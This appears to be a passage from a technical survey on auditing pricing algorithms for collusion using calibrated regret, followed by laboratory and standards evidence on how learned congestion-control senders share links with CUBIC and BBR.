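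$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

For ten prices and profits up to 1, this bound is 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. It assumes that the seller knows what its other prices would have earned, but other versions need only data on its own sales. A known construction turns algorithms like this into ones whose calibrated regret approaches zero. The algorithm must choose prices at random, because an adversary who can predict the next price can make that price worthless and every other price valuable, which keeps the regret of any deterministic rule at 1/2 or more per round.

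A seller can therefore satisfy the definition with any peer, even a hostile one. Like the regret guarantee for Vivace, however, this one takes the rivals' past behaviour as given, although they might have cut their prices too if the seller had charged less. Ignoring such reactions is a weakness on a network link, but Hartline and colleagues consider it right for pricing. A seller that allows for its rivals' reactions may conclude that undercutting would start a price war and that high prices pay better, and this reasoning sustains collusion. They quote Judge Breyer, who asked in a 1988 antitrust case how a court could order a firm to ignore "the likely reactions of its competitors" when setting prices. A limit on calibrated regret comes close to such an order, and a regulator could check it.

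### The audit

The regulator works from data that the algorithm records while it is in use. In the original version, the audit has four steps:

1. In every round, the seller logs the probability its algorithm gave to each price, the price it then drew, and the quantity it sold. Cryptographic methods can prove that the draw was honest.
2. The regulator estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. For the price posted in a given round, the estimate is the observed sales divided by the probability of posting that price. For all other prices it is zero. If the algorithm posts 0.60 in one round out of twenty, each sale at 0.60 counts twenty times, which on average makes up for the nineteen rounds without data.
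3. The regulator knows only a range for the seller's cost. For each cost in the range, it calculates the calibrated regret that the estimated sales imply, and it keeps the lowest figure. This is the seller's *plausible* regret, the most favourable reading of the data.
4. The regulator adds a margin of error, which shrinks as data accumulate and is wider when the algorithm rarely posts some prices. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target *r*.

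Given enough rounds, a seller whose true calibrated regret is at most *r* passes with probability at least 1 − *α*, and a seller whose plausible regret is 2*r* or more fails with at least the same probability. A sufficient number of rounds is

$$T = 2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the highest price and $\underline{\pi}$ the smallest probability that the algorithm ever gives to any price.

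With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.01, 95 per cent confidence and at least a 1 per cent chance of posting each price in every round, this number is about 170 billion rounds. An algorithm that explores too little can reach the 1 per cent minimum by posting a random price in one round out of ten, but that could add as much as 0.1 to its regret, ten times the target. To keep the addition below 0.005, it would have to give each price a chance of only 1 in 2,000, and the number of rounds would rise to 66 trillion. These are worst-case figures, and an actual audit might need far less data. Still, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) list the data requirement as a limitation of their approach, which they consider best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

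Auditing deployment data avoids the problems of reading the algorithm's code or testing it on simulated markets, because nobody has to choose the environments or the peers in advance. Hartline and colleagues object that reading code takes a lot of expert time, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little when the program is a neural network. Simulations can cover only a small part of the situations a pricing algorithm may face, and real markets may differ from the simulated ones. A developer could also build an algorithm that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software.

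A pass covers only one run of the algorithm. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or an honest one, and the coin picks the honest one. The seller passes, and the 2025 paper accepts that result. The paper proves that no test of the recorded data can reliably estimate the regret of the algorithm as a whole, including the branch that did not run. It therefore suggests that the law could require sellers to keep passing the audit.

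### When every seller passes

If every seller's calibrated regret goes to zero, the record of their prices approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint pattern of prices in which no seller, knowing only its own price for the round, could expect to gain by charging something else. Prices may move together in such a pattern. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then, and no sensible definition of collusion could include that.

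In the simplest market, a correlated equilibrium forces prices down almost to cost. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two sellers who have no costs and choose among the prices 1/*k*, 2/*k*, up to 1. All buyers go to the cheaper seller, and equal prices split them evenly. Suppose neither seller ever charges more than some price *x*. A seller that charges *x* makes a sale only if its rival also charges *x*, and then it gets only half the buyers. It would have won all of them by charging one step less. So if *x* is above 2/*k*, it is not a best reply and cannot be part of the equilibrium. The same argument then rules out the next price down, and so on. With 100 price levels, the argument continues down to 0.02, while the monopoly price in this market is 1.

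Having no plain regret is not enough for this result, because two sellers can both have none while their prices stay high. It is enough in some cases. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) summarises a result by Nadav and Piliouras that prices approach the competitive level as the number of sellers grows. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this happens with only two sellers if both use *mean-based* learners, which almost always choose from the prices with the best total record so far. Exponential weights is one such learner. But the time limit in their proof contains the factor $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of price levels. This factor is about $10^{78}$ for 20 price levels, so the theorem doesn't guarantee competitive prices within any period that matters to buyers.

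### When only one seller passes

Now suppose one seller, the learner, uses a certified algorithm. In every round, its rival ignores the learner and draws a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The market is the same as before, except that prices can take any value in that range.

If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale whenever the rival's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Its average profit is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 when *p* = 1/2. The rival's behaviour never changes, so an algorithm with vanishing regret ends up charging about 1/2 nearly all the time. The rival then sells only when its price is below 1/2, which is half the time. Those prices average 1/4, so it earns an average of 1/8 per round. Buyers pay the sum of the two profits, which averages 3/8 per round. With two certified sellers, the price would be close to 0.

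The learner has no regret of either kind, since no other price would have earned it more than its price of 1/2, and it passes the audit given enough data. The rival fails because it could have earned almost 1/2 per round by always charging slightly less than the learner, which puts its calibrated regret at about 3/8. A regulator who did not know the rival's cost would reach the same verdict, because even the assumption most favourable to the rival, a cost of 1/2, leaves a regret of 1/8.

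Yet randomizing its prices is profitable for the rival. If the rival always charged slightly less than 1/2, the learner would learn to undercut it, and repeated undercutting would push the price towards zero. By spreading out its prices, the rival keeps the learner at 1/2 and earns 1/8 per round instead of almost nothing.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a general version for any learner with vanishing regret, plain or calibrated, and any rival that earns at least as much as it would with uniformly random prices. Both sellers then earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however fine the price grid. To see why the learner also profits, suppose the rival earns *g* per round. It must have charged at least *g*/2 in at least a fraction *g*/2 of the rounds. A learner that always charged *g*/2 would have won at least half the buyers in those rounds, for an average profit of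 at least *g*²/8. A learner without regret must have done at least as well. The proved fractions are small. For the random rival, the proof guarantees a profit of about 0.01 per round, compared with 1/8 in the earlier calculation. They also extend the theorem to markets in which the higher-priced seller keeps some of the buyers.

They also treat the choice of algorithm as a game, in which each owner picks a program and the programs then set the prices. In one approximate Nash equilibrium of this game, one owner picks a learner whose calibrated regret vanishes, and the rival owner picks a program that draws its prices from a fixed distribution. The learner's owner has no reason to switch because the learner already finds the best reply to that distribution. The rival owner has no reason to switch either, because Deng, Schneider and Sivan had earlier proved that no strategy against such a learner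 does noticeably better than the best fixed distribution.

In numerical calculations with up to 200 price levels, that best distribution gave each seller about 1/*e*, or 0.37, per round. Buyers paid about 2/*e*, or 0.74, on average. The authors leave a proof for every number of price levels open, but continuous prices show where the constant comes from. Suppose the rival's price exceeds *p* with probability *a*/*p* for every *p* from *a* up to 1, which leaves a probability of *a* for a price of exactly 1. The learner then earns *p* × *a*/*p* = *a* at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment near the top is enough to make it settle just below 1. The rival sells whenever its price is lower than that and earns

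$$\int_a^1 p\cdot\frac{a}{p^2}\,dp = a\ln\frac{1}{a}$$

This is largest at *a* = 1/*e*, where both sellers earn 1/*e*.

The result bears on the definition of collusion. Calvano and colleagues, like many economists, require rewards and punishments and exclude high prices caused by a failure to optimise. This equilibrium has no threats, because the rival's prices do not depend on anything the learner does. Both owners choose their programs optimally, but the rival passes up an easy profit in each round. Whether that counts as a failure to optimise depends on whether a seller should treat the other seller's prices or the other seller's program as given. A ban on threats would allow both programs, but the audit would stop the rival.

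This is a problem for a certifier who controls only one seller, because the learner's certificate is correct but does not protect buyers. The learner's owner profits from the high prices and so has no reason to complain. The high prices depend on the rival's program, and they collapse if a second certified learner replaces it. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* argues more generally that any collusion with sustained high prices is fragile when sellers defect.

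### The reply, and a stricter audit

Hartline and colleagues reply that their rule would catch the rival because the rival's calibrated regret does not vanish. They study which outcomes a rule excludes, while Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study what causes high prices. The reply is a good one for a regulator who can audit the whole market, but it does not help a company or platform that can vouch only for its own algorithm.

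The 2025 paper also strengthens the case for calibrated regret with a result that involves no private information. It proves that in some markets an opponent can steer any mean-based learner so that both sellers charge more than the equilibrium price in a constant share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet their plain regret vanishes, so an audit of plain regret would pass them both.

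A small game shows how a mean-based learner goes wrong. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use it for another proof. Here it lasts 1,000 rounds, and the payoffs change halfway through:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 500 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 501 to 1,000 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

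The learner soon settles on action 1 and has earned about 250 by round 500. Action 1 then starts to lose 1 per round, but its total remains the highest for another 250 rounds, so the learner stays with it until its gains are gone. It then moves to action 3, which has a total of 0, because action 2 now earns 1 per round but still has a negative total from its early losses. The learner finishes with about 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no plain regret. Its calibrated regret is 1/4, since playing action 2 in place of action 3 would have earned it 250. An opponent who controls the change in payoffs can rely on this slow reaction.

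Hartline explains that when an algorithm's calibrated regret vanishes, an opponent can gain no more than it could by committing to a fixed strategy. But in the pricing game, a fixed strategy can still bring the average price to 0.74.

The 2025 paper also makes the audit usable for more sellers. The original audit works only if the algorithm gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round, which many sellers would refuse to do. A shop may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, for instance, or avoid the number 13. For prices the algorithm doesn't use, the new version makes the assumptions least favourable to the seller. Demand does not rise with price, so sales at an unused price cannot exceed sales at the nearest lower price the algorithm does use, and the regulator assumes they are equal. If the algorithm uses no lower price, the regulator assumes that every buyer would have bought. The seller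 passes if its regret under these assumptions, called *pessimistic* regret, is low.

Suppose a seller with a known cost of 0.1 always charges 0.60 and sells to 30 per cent of buyers, for a profit of 0.15 per round. The regulator assumes that the seller would also have sold to 30 per cent at 0.70, for a profit of 0.18, and to everyone at 0.55, for a profit of 0.45. The pessimistic regret is therefore at least 0.30, even if 0.60 is the best price. To pass, the seller has to try both higher and lower prices often enough to show that they would earn less. Hartline and colleagues prove that any test that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret must be at least as strict.

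Uncertainty about costs is a more serious gap. In the paper's experiment, two simple Q-learning sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, competed for a million rounds. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. Against a rival at 0.65, the best price is about 0.52 for a seller with a cost of 0.1 and 0.60 for one with a cost of 0.26, so the lower-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who knew the cost was close to 0.1 would fail this seller, but one who thought it could be 0.3 would pass it. Nobody had told the algorithm to act as if its costs were higher. The paper suggests investigating what costs are reasonable in each market and requiring vendors of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter.

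That comparison uses the regret estimates without the margin of error. At this simulation's exploration rate, the formula gives a margin of more than 100 after a million rounds, although no seller can earn more than 1 per round. The complete test would therefore have failed every seller, honest or not. The estimates may well be much more accurate than the formula implies, but a certificate needs a provable margin.

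Chassang and Ortner made a related proposal in 2023. As Hartline and colleagues describe it, each seller would attach a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to its algorithm so that the two together satisfy a no-regret property. The certified operator for network queues is similar in that it corrects a controller's proposed action before it takes effect. A wrapper provides assurance in advance, whereas the audit examines a completed run. But a wrapped seller is still a no-regret learner, so if it is the only such learner in the market, a rival that randomizes its prices can still keep prices high.

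### Coordination that passes the audit

Calibrated regret allows sellers' prices to move together, as the hotels' prices do, and colluders may be able to exploit that. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) examines bidders who coordinate while each bidder's bids keep the same distribution as in an honest market. Only the relationship between their bids changes, so tests based on price levels cannot detect the coordination.

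A regret audit does not detect the coordination either. Because honest bids contain some noise, even honest bidders have positive calibrated regret, roughly proportional to the square of the noise. The coordination does not raise regret above that level, and tighter coordination lowers it. Any threshold lenient enough to pass the honest bidders therefore also passes the coalition. In real market data, the paper estimates that a five-member coalition takes 4.6 or 10.6 per cent of the seller's revenue, depending on how the noise is measured. This does not contradict the theorem about markets where every seller passes, because the theorem requires regret to go to zero and a practical audit has to accept regret that is merely low.

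A regulator might respond by banning algorithms from exchanging any valuable information, even indirectly through the prices they set. Some recent laws and bills move toward such a ban. Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that it would conflict with the learning that the audit requires. They call information valuable if a player who acts on it earns more than any fixed action would have earned.

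The argument is easiest to follow in the three-action game. A learner with no calibrated regret has to play action 1 for the first 500 rounds, because it cannot know that the payoffs will change. After that, it can play action 1 at most 250 more times; any more and action 3 would have been a better substitute. It cannot play action 3, because action 2 would have been better. So it plays action 2 at least 250 times and earns a total of at least 250, while no fixed action earns more than 0. By the end, the learner's own choices contain valuable information about the opponent's play.

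The full theorem replaces the scripted change with an opponent that is learning. It covers opponents that abandon a slightly worse action gradually, as exponential weights and several other standard algorithms do. The games were built for the proof and, as the paper acknowledges, may not be representative. In the simple price competition described above, for instance, two certified sellers reach competitive prices. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that learning algorithms will exchange no useful information, but it does not show that the exchange in any particular market is harmless.

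Hartline and colleagues recommend statistical tests on deployment data, legal safe harbours for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of vendors that serve several competitors, rather than a ban. If the safe harbour depended only on calibrated regret, the coalition in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* could qualify for it.

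## Laboratory tests of learned congestion control beside older traffic

Proofs cover very few pairs of different sender designs, so most evidence on learned senders in mixed traffic comes from laboratory tests. Researchers put a learned sender and an older one, usually CUBIC, on the same link and measure how much bandwidth each gets.

Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, did this with Remy, a program that designs senders automatically. Remy starts with a crude table of rules for changing the window in response to delays and the spacing of acknowledgements. It simulates the table on a set of training networks, scores each connection by

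$$\log(\text{throughput}) - \delta \log(\text{delay})$$

and refines the table until the score stops rising, in most cases within a year of processor time. The authors used the finished senders as stand-ins for the best that a designer could build from given assumptions. If two senders differ in only one assumption, the gap between their results shows roughly what that assumption is worth.

One such assumption was about peers. The authors designed two senders for a link of about 10 megabits per second with a round trip of 100 milliseconds and a buffer of two bandwidth-delay products. The "TCP-naive" sender met only copies of itself in training. The "TCP-aware" sender spent half its training beside an imitation of NewReno, a variant of Reno. (TCP is the Internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery, and Reno and CUBIC are rules for its senders.)

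When each design ran only alongside copies of itself, the two got the same throughput, but the naive one had 55 per cent less queueing delay. Beside NewReno, the naive sender fell below its fair share, while the aware sender got its full share, with 36 per cent more throughput and 37 per cent less queueing delay than the naive one. Preparing for NewReno therefore more than doubled queueing delay when NewReno was absent. The aware sender was not simply more aggressive, because its queues were longer than the naive sender's among copies but shorter beside NewReno.

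The same experiments suggest that unfamiliar peers are harder to prepare for than unfamiliar links. On links of 22 to 44 megabits per second, a sender designed for speeds from 1 to 1,000 came within 3 per cent of the throughput of one designed for that narrow range, though with 46 per cent more queueing delay. But a sender designed for one or two flows caused long queues or repeated losses on a link shared by 100, and one designed for up to 100 flows wasted capacity when there were only a few.

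Sivaraman and colleagues also designed two senders with opposite goals, one weighting throughput ten times as heavily as delay and the other the reverse. When Remy designed them separately, the delay-sensitive sender suffered much longer delays on a shared link than it did alone. Designing them together reduced those delays, but the throughput-sensitive sender lost throughput, even on links without a delay-sensitive neighbour. Two companies that build their senders independently would not get this reduction in delay.

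### How four newer senders learned

Mazilu and colleagues tested Orca, Sage, Astraea and Vivace and compared them with CUBIC and BBR version 3. Their experiments ran for 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows. They used an emulated network, in which real programs exchange real packets while software on one computer imitates the link's speed, delay and buffer. For the three senders that use neural networks, they used the trained models that the designers had released.

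Orca, the hybrid in which a neural network rescales CUBIC's window, has no fairness term in its reward. Its designers expected fairness to come from rewarding high throughput combined with low delay, and from the underlying CUBIC rule. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, because the neural network may prevent the packet losses that CUBIC's fairness depends on.

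Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, logged how existing algorithms such as CUBIC and Vegas behaved on many emulated networks, then trained a neural network called Sage on the logs to outperform those algorithms. The logged algorithm ran alone in some runs and beside CUBIC in others, where the reward depended on how fairly it shared bandwidth.

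The logged algorithms ranked very differently in the two settings. Yen and colleagues counted how often each one came first or within 10 per cent of first. Vegas did so in 39 per cent of the solo scenarios, the highest share of the seven algorithms listed, but in only 0.6 per cent of the scenarios beside CUBIC, the lowest. CUBIC did so in 17 per cent of the solo scenarios and 67 per cent of the shared ones. The two scores measure different things, however, with solo flows scored on throughput and delay and shared links on fairness.

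Astraea's designers, Liao and colleagues, put fairness into the reward directly. They trained it with two to five flows on a link at once, and a central program compared the flows' recent average throughputs $x_i$. It then subtracted a penalty proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}}$$

from the reward, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the *n* throughputs. For two flows that split a link 60 to 40, this expression is 0.1, and if one flow takes everything it is 0.5. After deployment, each sender sees only its own measurements. All the flows in training ran the same neural network, so Astraea learned to be fair to copies of itself.

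Vivace has no training phase, and its fairness theorem covers only copies of itself.

### Beside copies of themselves

In the basic test, two flows shared a 100 Mbps link, and the second started 500 round trips after the first. Mazilu and colleagues compared the flows' throughput late in the run, with buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 bandwidth-delay products.

Astraea did best when conditions resembled its training. Two Astraea flows shared the link almost equally at round-trip times up to 140 milliseconds, the top of its training range, and less equally from 160 to 200 milliseconds. Fairness also declined at link speeds outside its training range. When four flows shared a link with a 200-millisecond round trip, they quickly settled at steady rates, but the one that started first kept far more bandwidth than the others. Astraea still used the link reasonably well under these conditions, so a test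 of one flow alone would probably have missed the problem.

Liao and colleagues had reported good fairness even at 200 milliseconds, with Astraea staying above 0.95 on Jain's index throughout. The index is 1 when all *n* flows get equal shares and 1/*n* when one flow gets everything. With two flows, an index of 0.95 still allows one to get 60 per cent more than the other. Mazilu and colleagues also suspect that the link itself enforced equal shares in some of the published tests.

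A newer sender, Jury, leaves link speed out of its neural network's inputs so that fairness will depend less on the range of link speeds used in training. Its designers report that this works far outside that range, but Mazilu and colleagues could not test it because they did not have the source code.

When two Orca flows shared a link with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, one consistently got more than twice as much throughput as the other, despite the CUBIC rule inside Orca. Sage flows shared well when the link had either of the two larger buffers, but unevenly at some delays with the smallest, which was outside Sage's training range. Vivace was about as fair as CUBIC when both flows had the same round-trip time. When the round-trip times differed, the flow with the shorter time dominated, probably because it completed its trials more often. Astraea avoided this problem by adjusting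 its window at fixed intervals, regardless of round-trip time.

### Beside CUBIC

Engineers call a sender *TCP-friendly* if it takes no more bandwidth from a standard TCP flow than another standard flow would. Mazilu and colleagues count a sender as friendly if it gets no more bandwidth than the CUBIC flow beside it. The table shows the results for one learned flow beside one CUBIC flow.

| | Buffer of 0.2 | Buffer of 1 | Buffer of 4 |
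|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Takes nearly everything | Depends on which flow starts first | Usually gets less than CUBIC, sometimes nothing |
| Sage | Often takes more than CUBIC, but results vary widely | Gives up most of the link | Gives up nearly everything |
| Astraea | Shares fairly evenly at most delays | Gives way, completely above 140 ms | Gives way, completely above 60 ms |
| Vivace | Gets less than CUBIC | Gets less than CUBIC | Gets less than CUBIC |

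Orca dominates with the small buffer because the buffer overflows often and CUBIC cuts its window each time, while Orca keeps sending aggressively. When several CUBIC flows joined one Orca flow at a round-trip time of 30 milliseconds, Orca got close to 100 times as much throughput as the average CUBIC flow. With five CUBIC flows on a link of 100 megabits per second, a ratio of 100 would leave each of them less than 1 megabit per second.

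With larger buffers, Astraea and Sage lose bandwidth to CUBIC because they respond to delay. Astraea's reward penalised delay, so it learned to shrink its window when the queue grows. This works when every flow runs Astraea, because they all shrink their windows and the queue drains. But CUBIC fills the space that Astraea gives up, so the delay persists and Astraea shrinks its window further. Sage, which learned partly from delay-based algorithms, behaves similarly. In one test it took most of the link at first but later lost all of it to CUBIC, so a shorter test would have wrongly suggested that Sage crowds out CUBIC.

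Astraea was trained with buffers from 0.1 to 16 bandwidth-delay products. Its fastest training links ran at 160 megabits per second according to Liao and colleagues, or 100 according to Mazilu and colleagues. At round trips of up to 140 milliseconds, all the tests beside CUBIC therefore fell within the training range. CUBIC itself was the only part of those tests missing from Astraea's training. A certifier who checked only that the network conditions matched the training would have expected no trouble.

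Liao and colleagues tested Astraea beside CUBIC only with a round trip of 30 milliseconds and a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product. Astraea shared the link acceptably, and Mazilu and colleagues confirmed the result. The gap of at least ten to one in Astraea's favour, mentioned earlier, occurred with the same round trip but a buffer of 0.2 bandwidth-delay products. With a buffer of 4, Astraea got a smaller share of the link than in the published test.

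The result for the small buffer is hard to reconcile with the two-flow test, in which Astraea was friendly to a single CUBIC flow at most delays. Mazilu and colleagues do not explain the difference. A buffer that small adds little delay, and Astraea's reward ignored small increases in delay, which may be why Astraea did not slow down. But that would not explain why several CUBIC flows fared so much worse than one.

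With a buffer of 1, Orca's results depended on which flow started first. When Orca started on an empty link, it measured the true base round-trip time and the full capacity, and then yielded little bandwidth to CUBIC. When CUBIC started first, Orca never had the link to itself, behaved less aggressively, and ended up with a share similar to CUBIC's. With a buffer of 4, Orca got no bandwidth if it started second. If it started first, the two flows' shares repeatedly approached equality and then diverged. A certificate for Orca beside CUBIC would therefore have to specify the starting order as well as the link and the peer, but the owner of a deployed sender usually does not control when other flows start.

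Sage also grew more aggressive as more CUBIC flows joined, even with buffers inside its training range. Yen and colleagues had seen the same trend in their own tests with three and seven CUBIC flows. Mazilu and colleagues conjecture that Sage trained beside only two CUBIC flows and learned to become more aggressive under pressure. Whatever the cause, good behaviour beside one CUBIC flow does not guarantee good behaviour beside seven.

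Vivace lost to CUBIC whichever flow started first. A single CUBIC flow cuts its window after a loss and then slowly refills the queue, and while the queue is changing, Vivace can often improve its score by slowing down. Vivace's designers had argued informally that CUBIC should not overwhelm it, but they assumed that CUBIC keeps the buffer full.

Vivace passes the test for TCP-friendliness in every column of the table. Sage and Astraea also pass with the large buffer, where they get very little of the link. The criterion protects older traffic but doesn't measure how the new sender fares. A sender that gives way to every CUBIC flow is close to useless to its owner, and Sivaraman and colleagues say that this weakness helped keep Vegas and other delay-based algorithms from wide adoption. An owner could respond by making the sender more aggressive, which would undo the friendliness measured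 in the test.

### Attempts to adjust the sender

In *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) tried three ways of making Aurora, an early neural-network sender, fairer. Aurora was trained with a single flow and a reward of 10 × throughput − 1,000 × delay − 2,000 × loss. Liao and colleagues had found that one Aurora flow left no bandwidth for others, but when Mbrice and Liu trained their own copy, two Aurora flows shared quite well. They think their training links, which randomly dropped up to 5 per cent of packets, may have made their copy more cautious.

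One of their modified versions incurred a penalty whenever its throughput exceeded its estimated fair share. Another received two extra inputs, an estimate of the number of competing flows and its own share of the capacity. In the third, they raised the weight on loss from 2,000 to 8,000. They tuned any adjustable settings by running the version beside an unmodified Aurora, then ran each version beside CUBIC. The table gives rates in megabits per second.

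| Sender | Jain's index beside unmodified Aurora | Its rate and Aurora's | Its rate as a multiple of CUBIC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 0.901 | – | 9.5 |
| Fair-share penalty | 0.876 | 2.3 and 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Extra inputs | 0.863 | 2.3 and 1.2 | 11.4 |
| Heavier weight on loss | 0.873 | 1.3 and 2.2 | 5.2 |

Alongside Aurora, the three versions look about equally fair, but none shares capacity as fairly as two unmodified Auroras do. Alongside CUBIC, only the version with the heavier weight on loss is fairer than the original, and the other two are less fair. Mbrice and Liu suggest that those two take more capacity when CUBIC slows down. The version with the heavier weight on loss slows down when packets are lost, regardless of which flow caused the congestion. It yields to Aurora but still takes five times as much capacity as CUBIC, so how aggressive it is depends on the algorithm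 it competes with.

The drop in the ratio from 9.5 to 5.2 did not help CUBIC much. The modified sender's throughput fell by 0.68 megabits per second on average, but CUBIC's rose by only 0.13, and the remaining capacity apparently went unused. Even beside the unmodified Aurora, CUBIC lost on average only about a quarter of the throughput it got alone, so much of the original ratio reflects how slow CUBIC was on these links even without competition. These results come from a course report that used a simple simulator and one training run for each setting, so another training run might change the ranking.

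Language models have also had trouble with older senders. In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) let GPT-4o-mini control a simulated sender's window. In the more flexible of their two designs, the model received recent window sizes, delays, throughput and losses at regular intervals and chose the next window. Three such senders gradually settled at nearly equal rates. When BBR replaced one of them, it dominated the other two on every link tested.

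Qin and colleagues traced this to ambiguous signals. Delay rises and throughput falls both when a competitor arrives and when the link itself slows down. The model responded cautiously in both cases, which let BBR take the bandwidth it gave up. They then changed the prompt so that the model would sharply enlarge its window if it inferred that competitors were taking its bandwidth. On one link with rapidly changing capacity, BBR's share fell from 66 to 50 per cent, still well above a third, and the average round-trip time rose slightly, from 88.8 to 89.5 milliseconds. The new prompt did not resolve the ambiguity, so the model might also enlarge its window when the link has merely slowed down.

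### What emulation can and cannot show

A repeatable emulated test can refute a general claim. Orca's results with the small buffer show that it does not always share well with CUBIC, and the recorded windows and delays help explain why. But they do not show how often this would happen on the Internet, which depends on how common such buffers are and what other traffic passes through them. In the tests, Mazilu and colleagues chose both the buffer size and the competing traffic.

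Test conditions can change whether learned senders or CUBIC appear more robust. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary to vary a link's capacity so as to hurt a given sender most. Orca's use of the link fell by 12 per cent and CUBIC's by 19, and the paper concludes that learned senders are generally more robust. In its main setup, the link's base delay stayed fixed at 10 milliseconds. Mazilu and colleagues changed both capacity and base delay every ten seconds, and CUBIC did best. Orca, Sage and Astraea all did badly, and Astraea achieved less than half the best possible throughput. Orca and Astraea use the lowest round-trip time recorded so far as the base value, so when the path gets longer, they treat the extra delay as congestion. Both experiments used a single flow, so neither measured the effect on other traffic.

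Emulation also tests a particular program rather than an algorithm. Vivace has two versions that behave very differently, and Mazilu and colleagues used the one that runs outside the operating system's kernel because the kernel version gave inconsistent results. They had to run Sage in a virtual machine, but the other senders gave consistent results both there and on the physical machine.

Tests on the real Internet avoid some of these problems but create others. Liao and colleagues sent Astraea's traffic between continents and measured an average throughput of 732 megabits per second, compared with 236 for Orca. Each run used one flow for a minute and recorded its throughput and delay. The researchers could not control the other traffic on the path, and they did not measure how Astraea's speed affected it.

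Even the emulated tests cover few peers. Mazilu and colleagues studied six algorithms, which can form 15 mixed pairs, but they tested only the five pairs that include CUBIC. They did not test the six pairs of learned senders or the four pairs in which a learned sender competes with BBR.

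## Approval criteria and searches for the most harmful pairing

Laboratory tests have covered a few pairs of algorithms on a limited range of links. Someone has to decide whether such tests are enough before a new algorithm is used on the Internet. The closest thing to official guidance on this is Duke and Fairhurst's RFC 9743, which the IETF published in March 2025 to replace a 2007 version.

### What the IETF asks for

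Duke and Fairhurst begin with links on which every flow uses the new algorithm. The algorithm has to back off under extreme congestion and should avoid long queues and heavy packet loss. Evaluators should examine how its flows divide the capacity and must consider how short and long flows affect each other. The first version of BBR failed to avoid heavy packet loss when the buffer was smaller than about 1.5 bandwidth-delay products.

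For mixed traffic, the mandatory peers include Reno and CUBIC, and evaluators should also consider other widely used algorithms. They must assess whether the candidate algorithm could starve other flows. They should also consider the real-time algorithms used for video calls, but many of the widely deployed ones lack complete public specifications, so evaluators can run experiments beside them but cannot analyse their rules.

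An algorithm for general use needs IETF consensus that it meets these criteria on ordinary wired and wireless paths and with simple first-in, first-out buffers. The IETF may approve a proposal despite poor results in special cases, such as satellite links or sudden route changes.

Duke and Fairhurst set almost no numerical limits. They leave it to the IETF community to weigh the results of each evaluation, and they say that a new algorithm need not be strictly friendly to Reno or CUBIC. They require the abstract of each specification to state whether the IETF agrees that the algorithm is safe for the Internet and to describe the environments where the IETF does not recommend using it. This puts in writing a limit on the environments the guarantee covers. The abstract need not list the peers, although the guidance asks for such a list for algorithms meant for data centres.

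Approval also tends to come after deployment. Duke and Fairhurst admit that deployment "is not, in fact, gated" by publication. CUBIC's designers described it in 2008, Linux made it the default, and it carried a significant fraction of Internet connections before the first IETF draft in 2015. It became a proposed standard in 2023. The rules partly require this order, because an algorithm for general use can get only Experimental status without evidence from Internet-scale deployment. The best evidence about a new algorithm therefore comes from running it among other people's traffic. Networks should not use an Experimental algorithm by default, and should use it only where someone is measuring it and can switch it off.

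BBR is now going through this process. *BBR Congestion Control Draft* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) proposes to publish it as Experimental once it has several large-scale deployments, a specification that different transport protocols can follow, and "fair sharing with other BBR flows, coexistence with Reno and Cubic", but does not specify how much coexistence is enough. There is also no standard set of tests yet. Mohit Tahiliani was still building an evaluation suite that complies with RFC 9743, according to the minutes of a July meeting of Internet congestion control researchers (ICCRG, *Minutes IETF126*, 2026).

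### Measuring harm

Engineers have usually measured sharing with Jain's index,

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the throughput of flow *i* and *N* the number of flows. If one of two flows gets 90 megabits per second and the other 10, the index is 100²/(2 × 8,200), or 0.61. It is 0.61 whichever flow gets the 90.

Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, consider this a serious fault in a deployment test. If the newcomer gets the 10, only the people who chose it suffer. They also object that fairness as a criterion leaves out delay and packet loss, and that equal sharing is so hard to achieve, even among copies of one algorithm, that designers excuse themselves from it. They add that a newcomer can look unfair without taking anything from anyone, because Reno cannot fill a 10-gigabit-per-second link even when it is the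 only algorithm using it.

They propose to measure *harm* instead, which compares a flow's performance beside a competitor with its solo performance:

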